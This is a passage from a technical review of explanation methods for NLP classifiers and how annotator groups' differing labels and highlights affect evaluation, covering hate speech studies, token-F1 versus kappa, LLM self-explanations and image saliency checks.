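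The two groups' labels clearly differ. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 within the target group and 0.43 within the control group, but only 0.35 across all six people. On 62 tweets, everyone in the target group saw hate speech and no one in the control group did; the reverse never happened. All six people agreed that a tweet was hateful only 13 times. Akhtar and colleagues also tried the other ways of dividing the six people into groups. Their polarisation index, which is high when groups agree internally but not with each other, averaged 0.14 for the real groups and at most 0.09 for any other division.

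The labels themselves can associate a word with hate speech more strongly for one group of annotators than for another. *Variationist* (2024), which presents a tool for finding such patterns, reports an example from another dataset, where the word "gay" was more indicative of the hateful label among straight annotators than among gay or bisexual ones. A classifier trained on one group's labels could learn that group's association.

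### Coloured trees for one tweet

The classifier that Mastromattei and colleagues explained is KERMIT (Zanzotto, Santilli and colleagues, 2020). It has two branches. One is an ordinary BERT, and the other takes the sentence's parse tree as input, a diagram of its grammar with the words as leaves and a node for each phrase. KERMIT assigns every possible subtree, or fragment of the tree, its own random vector of 4,000 numbers. It adds up the vectors of all the subtrees in the sentence, giving large ones less weight, and passes the sum through a small network. A final layer combines the two branches into a prediction.

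To explain the prediction, KERMIT uses LRP to pass the score back to the 4,000 numbers. The random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so multiplying the result by a subtree's vector roughly recovers that subtree's share. Each node's score is the sum of the shares of all the subtrees that contain it, and the software colours the tree accordingly. The colours cover only the syntax branch, so they would not show if BERT contributed most of a prediction.

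Both classifiers labelled the tweet "Time to kick Islam out of Britain" as hate speech. In the control group's classifier, the strongest activations were on the word "time", the node above it, and a large phrase with several levels of grammatical structure. In the target group's classifier, they were on single words, notably "kick", "Islam" and "Britain".

Mastromattei and colleagues then subtracted one tree from the other and set negative results to zero:

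contrast score = max(0, score in tree A − score in tree B)

Mostly phrases remained in the control group's tree, and mostly words in the target group's. The same pattern appeared in over 8,600 subtrees from several sentences that both classifiers labelled hateful. The active subtrees had an average depth of 1.7 in the control group's classifier and about 1 in the target group's.

The subtraction can produce differences that are unrelated to the classifiers' reasons. Suppose one classifier gives "Islam" 0.4 and "kick" 0.2, and a second gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The proportions are identical, but subtracting the first classifier's tree from the second's leaves 0.4 and 0.2, while the reverse leaves nothing. The classifier with larger scores would seem to have reasons that the other lacks. Dividing each tree's scores by their total before subtracting would fix this.

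The figure of 8,600 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. By KERMIT's definition, a seven-word sentence can have over a thousand subtrees, and they overlap heavily. All 8,600 also seem to come from the same two classifiers, so the comparison between groups of annotators has a sample of only one classifier per group.

### Classifiers that barely learned the task

Mastromattei and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on about 900 tweets, 80% of the total, and tested them on the rest. XLNet is another transformer, and KERM-HATE is KERMIT with extra layers on top. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten seeds.

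| Classifier | Control: accuracy | Control: macro-F1 | Target: accuracy | Target: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.61 ± 0.33 | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.45 ± 0.16 | 0.39 ± 0.19 |
| XLNet | 0.70 ± 0.29 | 0.42 ± 0.14 | 0.53 ± 0.22 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| KERMIT | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.12 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| KERM-HATE | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.11 | 0.48 ± 0.05 |

Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, so a classifier that labels everything harmless scores just under 0.5. If the control group labelled 92% of the test tweets harmless, such a classifier would have an accuracy of 0.92 and a macro-F1 of 0.48. KERM-HATE's scores on the control labels are almost exactly the same. Mastromattei and colleagues chose to explain KERMIT instead because it was better at recognising the hateful class.

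On the target group's labels, KERMIT was less accurate than a classifier that never detects hate speech. According to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition that used the same dataset, all six annotators agreed on 69% of the tweets. Since only 13 of those were hateful, the target group must have considered at least 68% of all tweets harmless. Always answering "harmless" would therefore be right about 68% of the time or more, compared with KERMIT's 55%. KERMIT probably did worse partly because training gave extra weight to the rare class, which encourages false alarms. Even so, it had learned little, since tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 0.50 and a macro-F1 of 0.45 if a fifth of the tweets were hateful.

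The results were also unstable. BERT's accuracy on the control labels had a standard deviation of 0.33, which suggests that some runs labelled nearly everything harmless and others nearly everything hateful.

A classifier can learn the target group's labels. Akhtar and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.74 for a BERT trained on them, but only 0.51 for one trained on the control group's labels. The syntax branch can also learn to classify tweets. In *Syntax and prejudice*, Mastromattei et al. (2022) trained KERMIT and KERM-HATE on three datasets of about 17,000 to 92,000 tweets, with three or four classes each. Macro-F1 was 0.51 to 0.54 for KERMIT and 0.54 to 0.86 for KERM-HATE, while always choosing the most common class would give at most 0.33. The main problem with the Brexit classifiers was probably that they had too few tweets, especially hateful ones.

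A method could explain such classifiers with perfect faithfulness, and the trees would still reveal very little about what either group finds hateful.

### Separating the labels from the seed

Even with better classifiers, one tree per group would not be enough to show that differences between the trees come from the annotators. The French news classifiers had very different explanations despite sharing all their labels, so two Brexit classifiers could also have different trees for reasons unrelated to the annotators. Mastromattei and colleagues averaged their performance figures over ten seeds but report no comparison of the trees from different seeds.

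The comparison needs a reference level:

group effect = average distance between explanations from different groups − average distance between explanations from the same group

The distance between two explanations could be one minus their correlation, or the difference in the depth of their active subtrees. Ten seeds per group give 100 pairs of classifiers from different groups and 90 pairs from the same group. The reported difference in depth was about 0.7, which is almost no evidence that the labels matter if two classifiers trained on the same labels typically differ by 0.6, but the labels probably do matter if that typical difference is 0.1.

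A group effect can be real even if results vary between seeds. In their experiments with random labels, Kamp and colleagues compared the top-scoring tokens from ten seeds with those from ten simulated random models. The biases formed a reproducible pattern across seeds, even though individual seeds could disagree. A preference for words over phrases could likewise be real on average but not show up in any single pair of trees.

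A difference between the groups' classifiers could still simply reflect how many tweets each group labelled hateful. The target group apparently labelled more, so its classifier had more examples to learn individual words from, while the control group's classifier may have memorised whole phrases from a few tweets. One could check this by removing tweets labelled hateful from the target group's training data until both classifiers have the same number.

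One could also regroup the annotators. Six people can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and Akhtar and colleagues' polarisation index was highest for the real split. If background also shapes the explanations, they should differ most between classifiers trained on the real groups. With ten seeds per group, this takes 200 training runs, which is feasible with 900 short texts. However, the real split would rank first one time in ten by chance, so a convincing result needs more annotators.

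More annotators would also make the labels less noisy. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of over 110 works on annotator disagreement, cite a study in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. In a group of three, one changed answer is often enough to reverse the majority. Xu and Jurgens also warn that group membership does not uniformly predict how an individual will label a text.

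### Left-wing, right-wing and neutral tweets

Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, studied political bias with a larger German dataset and SHAP. They started from 5,147 offensive and 10,420 harmless tweets that people had labelled. They kept the offensive ones and replaced the harmless ones with tweets from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a politically neutral sample, matching the mix of topics. They counted all the new tweets as harmless without having anyone label them, because they assumed that tweets still available within a network were acceptable to its members.

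For each of the three sources, they trained bidirectional LSTMs on ten samples, with three splits into training and test data per sample. The average F1 was 84.8% for neutral tweets, 83.1% for left-wing and 78.7% for right-wing. They then took one classifier per source and explained its predictions for two randomly chosen tweets that the left-wing or right-wing classifier had misclassified. The first, which people had labelled offensive, mocks "Gutmenschen", a derogatory German word for do-gooders. The second, labelled harmless, suggests that Angela Merkel would be long gone if the people ("Volk") could elect the chancellor directly.

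| | Left-wing | Neutral | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tweet: probability of "offensive" | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| SHAP score of "Gutmenschen" | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Second tweet: probability of "offensive" | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| SHAP score of "Merkel" | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| SHAP score of "Volk" | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The explanation of the first tweet makes sense. The left-wing and right-wing classifiers' probabilities differ by 0.45, and their scores for "Gutmenschen" differ by 0.36. If the classifiers have similar baseline outputs, this word accounts for four fifths of the gap. Wich and colleagues point out that the word and its variants occur 54 times in the right-wing tweets, all of which counted as harmless, and 38 times in the left-wing ones.

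But the neutral tweets contain the word 39 times, almost as often as the left-wing ones, and its score there is 0.09 lower, so something other than frequency must cause the difference. "Volk" fits the political interpretation even less well, because its score is highest in the neutral classifier. The researchers had already trained 30 classifiers per source, so they could have explained the same tweets with all of them and seen which differences persisted. They describe this part of their experiment as a proof of concept.

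The design also mixes up what people write with how they judge it. The left-wing classifier gave "Kanzler" ("chancellor") a positive score of 0.08, which Wich and colleagues attribute to the word's absence from the harmless left-wing tweets. The score therefore doesn't mean that left-wing readers find the word offensive. The researchers acknowledge that a dataset labelled by people of different political orientations would be better.

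### Changing only the labels

In an older study, *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) came closer to a controlled test by keeping the comments the same and varying only whose ratings counted. They used Wikipedia comments that had each been rated for toxicity by ten people. For each comment, they drew ten ratings at random, with replacement, from the men, the women or a balanced mix, and repeated this to get ten training sets of each kind.

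Binns and colleagues used logistic regressions, which give every word or pair of words a fixed weight. Readers can see the reasons for a prediction directly in the weights, without an attribution method that could distort them. The men's and women's classifiers had largely the same most offensive terms, averaged over the ten classifiers of each kind. The weights tended to be higher in the men's classifiers, and the few that were higher in the women's differed only slightly.

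The predictions barely changed either. The men's classifiers detected 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women did. The women's classifiers detected 47% and 43%. Differences can become this small when researchers hold the texts fixed and average over several classifiers. Labels could still matter more in other cases, because men and women may disagree less about Wikipedia comments than immigrants and locals do about Brexit tweets.

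Nobody seems to have published an equally careful comparison of attributions for transformers trained on different groups' labels. Xu and Jurgens's list of open challenges in January 2026 still included interpretability methods that account for disagreement.

Newer models allow a cleaner version of the experiment. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) trains a single classifier that takes the annotator's identity along with the text and predicts how that person would label it. The task is language inference, and a second component writes an explanation for each annotator, but the same kind of classifier could be trained on hate speech and explained with word scores. Researchers could then change only the annotator and keep the network's weights fixed, so the seed could not cause the difference between two explanations of a text. The seed could still affect what the network had learned about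 each annotator, so researchers should repeat the training with several seeds.

### When the explanation should change

If different labels produce different classifiers, a faithful method has to explain them differently. Suppose one group labels a tweet hateful whenever it contains a certain slur, and another only when the slur comes with a threat. With s = 1 if the slur is present and t = 1 if the threat is, two classifiers that have learned these rules could be:

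f₁ = 2s − 1,  f₂ = 2st − 1

A score above zero means "hateful". Both classifiers give +1 to a tweet that contains a slur and a threat. Removing the slur lowers both scores to −1. Removing the threat leaves the first classifier's score unchanged but lowers the second's to −1. Occlusion therefore gives the threat a score of 0 for the first classifier and 2 for the second, and both are correct. A method that gave the threat the same occlusion score for both would be wrong about at least one of them.

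Two classifiers with such a difference can agree on one tweet and then disagree on another that contains the slur without the threat. Akhtar and colleagues' two BERT classifiers disagreed on 24% of their test tweets, nearly always in the same direction. Classifiers that differ this much on other texts may well label "Time to kick Islam out of Britain" hateful for different reasons.

Changing the tweet could help to show whether the trees describe those reasons correctly. *Syntax and prejudice* includes an experiment of this kind, in which KERM-HATE labelled "Max is an African boy" offensive and "Max is an American boy" harmless. For the Brexit classifiers, one could replace "Islam" with the name of a political party. If the trees are right, the score should fall further in the target group's classifier than in the control group's. If it does, the difference between the trees would reflect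 a real difference between the classifiers, whether from the labels or from the seed, rather than a defect of LRP.

Mastromattei and colleagues go further and suggest that the trees help us understand each group's motivations. But the six annotators gave only labels, and a classifier can reproduce labels by relying on words the annotators never considered.

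## Whose highlighted words a model's explanation matches

Nobody knows which words the annotators of the Brexit tweets would have marked. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked people to label texts and mark the words that supported each label, and recorded each person's age and ethnicity. They compared the marked words with explanations of 16 transformers. On film and product reviews, the explanations usually overlapped more with the words that older people had marked, but the difference is small and may come mostly from how many words each group marked.

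### Six groups and three datasets

Jakobsen and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Their final sample had 744 people in six equal groups: Black, Latino and White participants, each divided into people under 36 and over 37. They excluded another 185 people, mostly because the ethnicity they gave in the survey differed from the one on their Prolific profile. Many Latino participants, for example, described themselves as White. The researchers note that such answers need not be mistakes, so the six groups are more clearly separated in the sample than in the population.

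Each participant labelled about ten texts from one of three datasets: DynaSent (480 sentences from customer reviews), SST-2 (263 sentences from film reviews) or CoS-E (500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). Participants chose the label themselves, then marked the words that supported it. Annotators for other datasets often receive the label and have to justify it, so they can end up explaining someone else's decision.

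One person from each group annotated each text. All six annotators chose the same label for 209 texts from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E, and the comparisons of marked words use only these texts. Even when they agreed on the label, people marked different words, as the readers of the French news excerpts did. For example, one CoS-E question asks where you would find people standing in a line outside. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that people who all answer "bus depot" could reasonably mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

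### How token-F1 measures overlap

To compare two sets of marked words, the researchers used token-F1:

token-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the explanation's words that the person also marked. Recall, R, is the share of the person's words that the explanation includes. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no word in common.

In an invented example, a ten-word review reads "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful". An attribution method gives its highest scores to "wonderful", "acting" and "thin", in that order. Reader A marked "truly wonderful", and reader B marked "the acting is truly wonderful". An explanation made of the top three words shares one word with reader A's marked words, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and token-F1 is 0.40. It shares two words with reader B's, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/5 and token-F1 is 0.50.

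| Words in the explanation | Token-F1 with reader A | Token-F1 with reader B |
|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "wonderful", "acting" | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "wonderful", "acting", "thin" | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The attribution scores are the same in every row, but the explanation matches reader A's highlights better when it includes one word and reader B's better when it includes two or three. Which reader's highlights it appears to match therefore depends only on the cut-off.

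Researchers set this cut-off in different ways. Jakobsen and colleagues multiplied each text's length by the average share of words that the group in question had marked in that dataset. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses a fixed number of words for each dataset, such as three for SST-2, which is half of a six-word sentence but a tenth of a thirty-word one.

### Which groups the explanations matched

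Jakobsen and colleagues fine-tuned the 16 transformers on the datasets' original labels. They explained the models' predictions with LRP and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers into one score per token. With LRP, the average token-F1 between the explanations and the words people highlighted was 0.29. The average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups of people was 0.054.

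On the two sentiment datasets, LRP explanations matched the words highlighted by older annotators better than those highlighted by younger ones within each ethnic group, except among White annotators on SST-2, where they matched the younger group better. On CoS-E, the groups hardly differed.

People's highlighted words matched one another much better than they matched the explanations. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reports a token-F1 of 0.5 to 0.6 between the groups. Young Black annotators had the lowest agreement with the others on the sentiment texts, and White annotators had the highest on average. But each text had only one annotator per group, so the data cannot show whether people agree more within a group than across groups.

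### What random words would have scored

Token-F1 does not correct for chance. If a person marks 30% of a text and a program picks 30% of the words at random, then on average the person will have marked 30% of the program's words, and the program will have picked 30% of the person's. Precision, recall and token-F1 will all be about 0.30. In these three datasets people marked 31.5% of the words on average, so random words would score 0.31 or a little less. The average score of 0.29 is therefore about what one would expect from explanations unrelated to people's highlights. The best model, DistilRoBERTa, scored somewhat higher, at 0.36.

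The same arithmetic affects the comparison between groups, because a group that marks more words is easier to match by luck. These are the average shares of words that each group marked:

| | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent, older | 33.7% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| DynaSent, younger | 32.5% | 29.8% | 29.1% |
| SST-2, older | 32.1% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| SST-2, younger | 25.1% | 27.8% | 32.7% |
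| CoS-E, older | 31.9% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| CoS-E, younger | 32.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |

On the sentiment datasets, older annotators marked more words than younger ones in every ethnic group, except for White annotators on SST-2. The overlap between the models' explanations and the annotators' words follows the same pattern, with the same exception. The share of words marked differs between the highest and lowest groups by 5.6 percentage points on DynaSent, 7.6 on SST-2 and 2.2 on CoS-E. Random explanations would therefore produce an average gap in overlap of about 0.05, almost the same as the reported 0.054.

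It is hard to tell here whether the models' explanations match older annotators better because of their age or because they marked more words. Age may still matter, since the shares cover all the texts, not just the unanimous ones, and the words highlighted by the better models were not random.

Cohen's kappa, which Brandl and Eberle use instead of F1 for this reason, would help to separate the two:

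κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example with the three-word explanation, the method and reader A agree on seven of the ten words, and 6.2 would be expected by chance, so kappa is 0.08/0.38, or 0.21. The method and reader B agree on six words, and five would be expected by chance, so kappa is 0.20, and reader B no longer has the advantage seen with token-F1. Jakobsen and colleagues published their annotations, so anyone could repeat the comparison between age groups with kappa.

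### Why a good match need not be faithful

Even a large and reliable difference between groups would be a difference in plausibility, not faithfulness. If a classifier's prediction depends on the word "but", a faithful explanation has to include it, which lowers the explanation's token-F1 because few people highlight that word. An unfaithful method that always picked adjectives would score higher.

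The classifiers were the same for all six groups, unlike the hate speech classifiers that learned from one group's labels. Only the highlighted words used as the reference changed, so a difference in scores between groups cannot mean that a model processed a text differently. The score also depends on the attribution method, and Jakobsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which LRP and attention rollout often gave uncorrelated results.

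They acknowledge that they measure plausibility. Yet they suggest that models that are right for reasons only some groups accept will probably be less robust for the other groups. This would follow only if the explanations showed the models' real reasons.

Larger models were generally more accurate, but their explanations tended to overlap less with people's highlights. With attention rollout, the decline was significant on all three datasets. With LRP, it was significant only on DynaSent, and overlap rose significantly with size on CoS-E. The decline is similarly ambiguous, because larger models may rely on words that people don't expect, or the explanation methods may work less well on them. For instance, attention rollout has to combine more layers in a larger model. The gap between groups showed no relation to model size.

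Human highlights are also an imperfect record of human reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. According to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), highlights in datasets of single texts tend to include more evidence than the prediction needs. A model that relies on one of three equally good adjectives would then have low recall against the highlights, even though the annotator also marked that adjective as evidence.

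### Asking the model for its own evidence

A user can also ask a language model which words decided its answer. Brandl and Eberle compared these self-explanations with LRP and with human highlights for four open models: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral. For sentiment, they used the SST-2 sentences that Jakobsen and colleagues had annotated, and 250 others with Danish and Italian translations. For a harder task, they used news articles that annotators had checked for signs of forced labour, as the International Labour Organization defines them.

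Each model first classified the text. If the answer was correct, the researchers asked for the words that supported it. Without a limit, the models listed about 80% of the words in a film review, while people had marked about 30%, so for the reviews the researchers asked for no more words than people had marked. For LRP, they took as many top-scoring tokens as people had marked.

| Kappa with human highlights | Self-explanations | LRP |
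|---|---|---|
| English film reviews | 0.53–0.60 (Mixtral 0.32–0.35) | none to slight |
| Danish and Italian film reviews | 0.54–0.59 for Llama 3.1, mostly lower for the others | about 0 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.24–0.44 | about 0 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.15–0.37 | about 0 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.15–0.27 | about 0 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.06–0.16 | about 0 |

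Self-explanations were clearly more plausible than LRP. On the film reviews, all the models except Mixtral exceeded the token-F1 of 0.5 to 0.6 that Jakobsen and colleagues found between their annotator groups. That comparison slightly favors the models, because Brandl and Eberle scored them on those sentences against the words that most of about eight annotators had marked. A majority's choices are less idiosyncratic than one person's, so they are easier to match.

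Brandl and Eberle also masked the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The drop was similar for self-explanations, LRP and human highlights, and they conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification. The result for human highlights weakens this conclusion, because the annotators had no access to the models. A model could therefore pass this test by naming words that usually indicate sentiment, without using any information about how it reached its answer.

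Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that this is likely. A language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. They also warn that convincing explanations can make wrong answers look right. Brandl and Eberle could not detect this problem in their experiment because they asked for explanations only when the answer was correct.

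LRP may also have been at a disadvantage because the models had to answer with a letter, and LRP explained the token for the correct class. The most relevant tokens were usually in the instructions, not in the review or article. LRP's low overlap with human highlights might therefore partly reflect faithfulness, since the instructions help determine which letter the model writes. Brandl and Eberle tried a contrastive version, which explains why the model chose one answer over the other, but it made no consistent difference.

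### Scoring explanations against all the highlights

Most studies merge the annotators' highlights into one reference. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. A hard reference keeps the words that a majority marked. A union reference keeps every word that anyone marked. A soft reference gives each word a graded weight, so a word that two of three annotators marked counts more than a word that only one marked. The comparison uses two hate speech datasets. HateXplain has about 20,000 English posts with three annotators per post, and HateBRXplain has about 7,000 Portuguese comments with two experts per comment.

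One of their examples shows how much depends on this choice. Three annotators marked six, eight and five words in a post that insults supporters of immigration. All three marked "immigration", but only the second marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees". A model trained on hard references highlighted six words, exactly the majority's choice. A model trained on soft references highlighted nine, exactly the union. Token-F1 can be worked out from the published lists:

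| Explanation | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on hard references | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Model trained on soft references | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The first model is closer to the three annotators on average (0.87 against 0.82), and both models match the worst-matched annotator equally well. Muscato, Chen and colleagues think the second model captures the diversity of the highlights better. It does include the second annotator's words, but a plain list of nine words doesn't show that all three annotators marked "immigration" and only one marked "idiot".

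Graded scores can preserve that information, and the researchers assess them with AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. AUPRC summarises precision and recall as the cut-off moves from the top-ranked word to the whole text. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses mean average precision, a closely related score. Both avoid an arbitrary cut-off, but neither corrects for chance, so a random ranking scores higher when people have marked more words.

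The models in this study were not ordinary classifiers explained after training. Each learned from the human highlights as well as the labels. In the method with the best overlap, training pushed the weights of one attention head towards the highlights, and those weights then served as the explanation. These are its results:

| Highlights used in training | HateXplain: token-F1 | HateXplain: AUPRC | HateBRXplain: token-F1 | HateBRXplain: AUPRC |
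|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Soft, KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Soft, cross-entropy | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

KL divergence and cross-entropy are two ways of penalising the difference between the attention weights and the highlights. Muscato, Chen and colleagues conclude that both kinds of score favour softer references, but for plausibility this is true only on HateXplain with KL divergence. On HateBRXplain, the hard reference did best. This makes sense because a majority vote discards little when people largely agree, and the two experts' highlights on HateBRXplain had an overlap of 0.67 (shared words divided by all the words either marked), compared with only 0.35 on HateXplain. The study used one random seed, so small differences in the table may not hold with other seeds.

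High overlap is also weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful when the model was trained to produce that overlap. A model can learn to focus one attention head on the words people mark and still base its prediction on something else.

Five people of different ages, genders and nationalities also rated explanations of forty posts. Their ratings varied widely. The explanation of a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts got plausibility ratings of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 5. They also rated faithfulness, though Jacovi and Goldberg warn against having people judge it.

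### The same words and different labels

Jakobsen and colleagues left out texts with conflicting labels because they expected people who disagree on the label to mark different words. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found no such pattern in HateXplain posts that some annotators called hate speech and others called merely offensive. Pairs of annotators who chose different labels shared 58.6% of their marked words on average, and pairs who chose the same label shared 56.8%, a difference well within chance. Some pairs marked exactly the same words but chose different labels.

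Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that these annotators mostly saw the same evidence but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. With three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers can't tell whether culture or personal habit explains the difference. Either way, an explanation could match the words highlighted by two annotators who disagree and still not show why one of them objects to the prediction.

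Sentences can express more than highlights can. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* uses 488 pairs of texts for which four annotators judged whether one text follows from the other and wrote a sentence explaining each judgement. It trains two versions of a program to write such sentences for each annotator. One received a text prompt describing the annotator, and the other also received the classifier's internal representation of the text and the annotator. Their sentences scored 51.0 and 53.4, respectively, for similarity to the annotators' own, where 100 means the same meaning. The second version's scores for individual annotators ranged from 45.8 to 59.6.

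The study calls these similarities faithfulness, but a comparison with human explanations measures plausibility. The scores also don't show that the explanations are personal, which would require the sentence written for one annotator to resemble that annotator's own explanation more than the other three annotators' explanations.

The study also reports that adding explanations raised macro-F1 for the labels from 70.5 to over 92. The explanations probably did not cause this increase, because neither version could change the classifier. The first had no connection through which training could adjust the classifier, and the second kept the classifier's weights frozen.

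### Asking a model to consider several perspectives

Prompting takes fewer resources and can also bring in other views. In *Seeing All Sides*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026) told four open language models that a task was subjective and asked them to consider different perspectives. For the Brexit tweets, the prompt mentioned Muslim immigrants and people from other backgrounds. Across five datasets in English, Arabic and Italian, the best of these prompts brought the models' probabilities closer to the distribution of annotators' votes than ordinary prompts did.

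They then tested whether the prompts affected faithfulness. They explained predictions with integrated gradients, masked the three top-scoring tokens and checked whether the prediction changed. On the Brexit tweets, it changed in 80% of cases with the multi-perspective prompt and 40% with the ordinary one. On Italian posts that might be ironic, it changed in 60% of cases with either prompt.

Each percentage comes from only five texts, so on the Brexit tweets the multi-perspective prompt leads by four texts to two. If the prompts made no difference, it would lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The researchers picked the five texts separately for each prompt, choosing those where the model came closest to the annotators' votes. A prompt that makes a model less certain could also make its answers easier to overturn, no matter which words are masked. Masking three random words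 would have been a useful control.

None of this shows whether the model used words that immigrants would have marked, because the test included no human highlights. The study's evidence about perspectives concerns the labels, and even for those, prompts that asked for a single majority label worked best on all three English datasets, including one where annotators fully agreed on only 42% of the texts.

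### One human reference or several

The best argument for a single reference is that individual highlights contain mistakes, and treating every odd highlight as a perspective would preserve them. People answer inconsistently, and Xu and Jurgens note that some crowd workers give poor labels to earn money faster. In the dataset behind *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, annotators later reviewed one another's explanations, and agreement rose substantially once the researchers removed those that failed the review.

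A single reference also suits tasks with a fixed definition. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, distinguishes guidelines that prescribe one interpretation from guidelines meant to record how people differ. Identifying forced labour calls for the first kind, because an annotator who overlooks illegal overtime described in an article is wrong. Deciding whether a joke about girls in the Boy Scouts is hateful calls for the second kind, unless a platform has written a rule that settles it.

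For questions without such a rule, merging has drawbacks. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that one reference turns several valid views into a single standard. Merging can also produce a reference that doesn't represent any reader's view. If three readers of "truly awful, terrible" each mark a different word, a majority reference is empty and every explanation scores zero. Those readers might not disagree, since either adjective is enough to show that the review is negative. A union reference handles this case better, but it also includes every careless mark.

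When an explanation is compared with several annotators' highlighted words, the scores have to be combined. Averaging them favours explanations that suit most annotators, while taking the lowest favours explanations that don't match any annotator badly. The highest score is easy to inflate, because adding annotators makes an explanation more likely to match at least one of them.

Grouping annotators by demographics is not always appropriate either. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) finds that annotators' demographics predict their ratings well in some datasets, such as one on toxic comments, but poorly in one on the safety of conversations. More than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* do not report demographics.

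It is therefore better to collect and publish each person's highlights separately, because they can't be recovered once merged into a majority version. Researchers can then report how well an explanation matches each person's highlights, alongside how well random words and other people's highlights match them. A separate reference for each group makes sense if people in the same group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Testing this requires at least two people from each group to highlight every text, and Jakobsen and colleagues had only one.

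## Heat maps on images compared with highlights on text

In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato and colleagues list as a limitation that explanation methods for language often fail to provide "the clarity of insights observed in other domains". They don't test this claim or name the other domains, but the obvious comparison is with image classifiers, where the same methods score pixels and software overlays the scores on the picture as a heat map.

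People can usually take in a heat map on a photograph faster than a set of coloured words, so image maps are clearer in that sense. But a map that is easier to read doesn't necessarily describe the classifier more accurately, and some of the clearest-looking image maps turned out to depend very little on the classifier.

### Why maps on photographs are easier to take in

When a heat map marks 5,000 pixels of a dog, neighbouring pixels merge into a patch, and the viewer sees a head or a paw rather than 5,000 separate scores, even if the method has missed some of it. Words don't merge like this, and a word's role often depends on a distant word. In "The film is not, whatever its admirers may tell you, good", six words separate "not" from "good", and highlighting both doesn't show that "not" reverses "good".

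A viewer can also compare the heat map with the dog in the image. Most people would outline the dog in nearly the same place, whereas people who agree on a text's label often mark different words. But the outline only helps the viewer judge whether the map is plausible. If a classifier recognises dogs by the lawn behind them, a map that neatly covers the dog looks plausible but is wrong, because it should highlight the lawn.

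Removing pixels, like removing words, can produce inputs unlike the classifier's training data, which is known as the out-of-distribution problem. This makes the advantage of images over text smaller than it looks, even though a photograph with a blurred patch is still a photograph, while a sentence missing a word may be ungrammatical or mean something else. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of an image network called ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there. The original network had failed mainly because the altered pictures were unlike its training data.

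Heat maps on images and highlights on text both show where the evidence is but not how the classifier used it. A bright patch on a dog's ear could mean that the network responded to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of the fur. Viewers may not notice that this information is missing, because they recognise an ear and supply a reason themselves. The gap is easier to notice in text when a method highlights the word "it" or a full stop.

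### Convincing maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether image heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new maps with the original. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so if its map matches the original, the original can't be showing what the trained network learned. They tested Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

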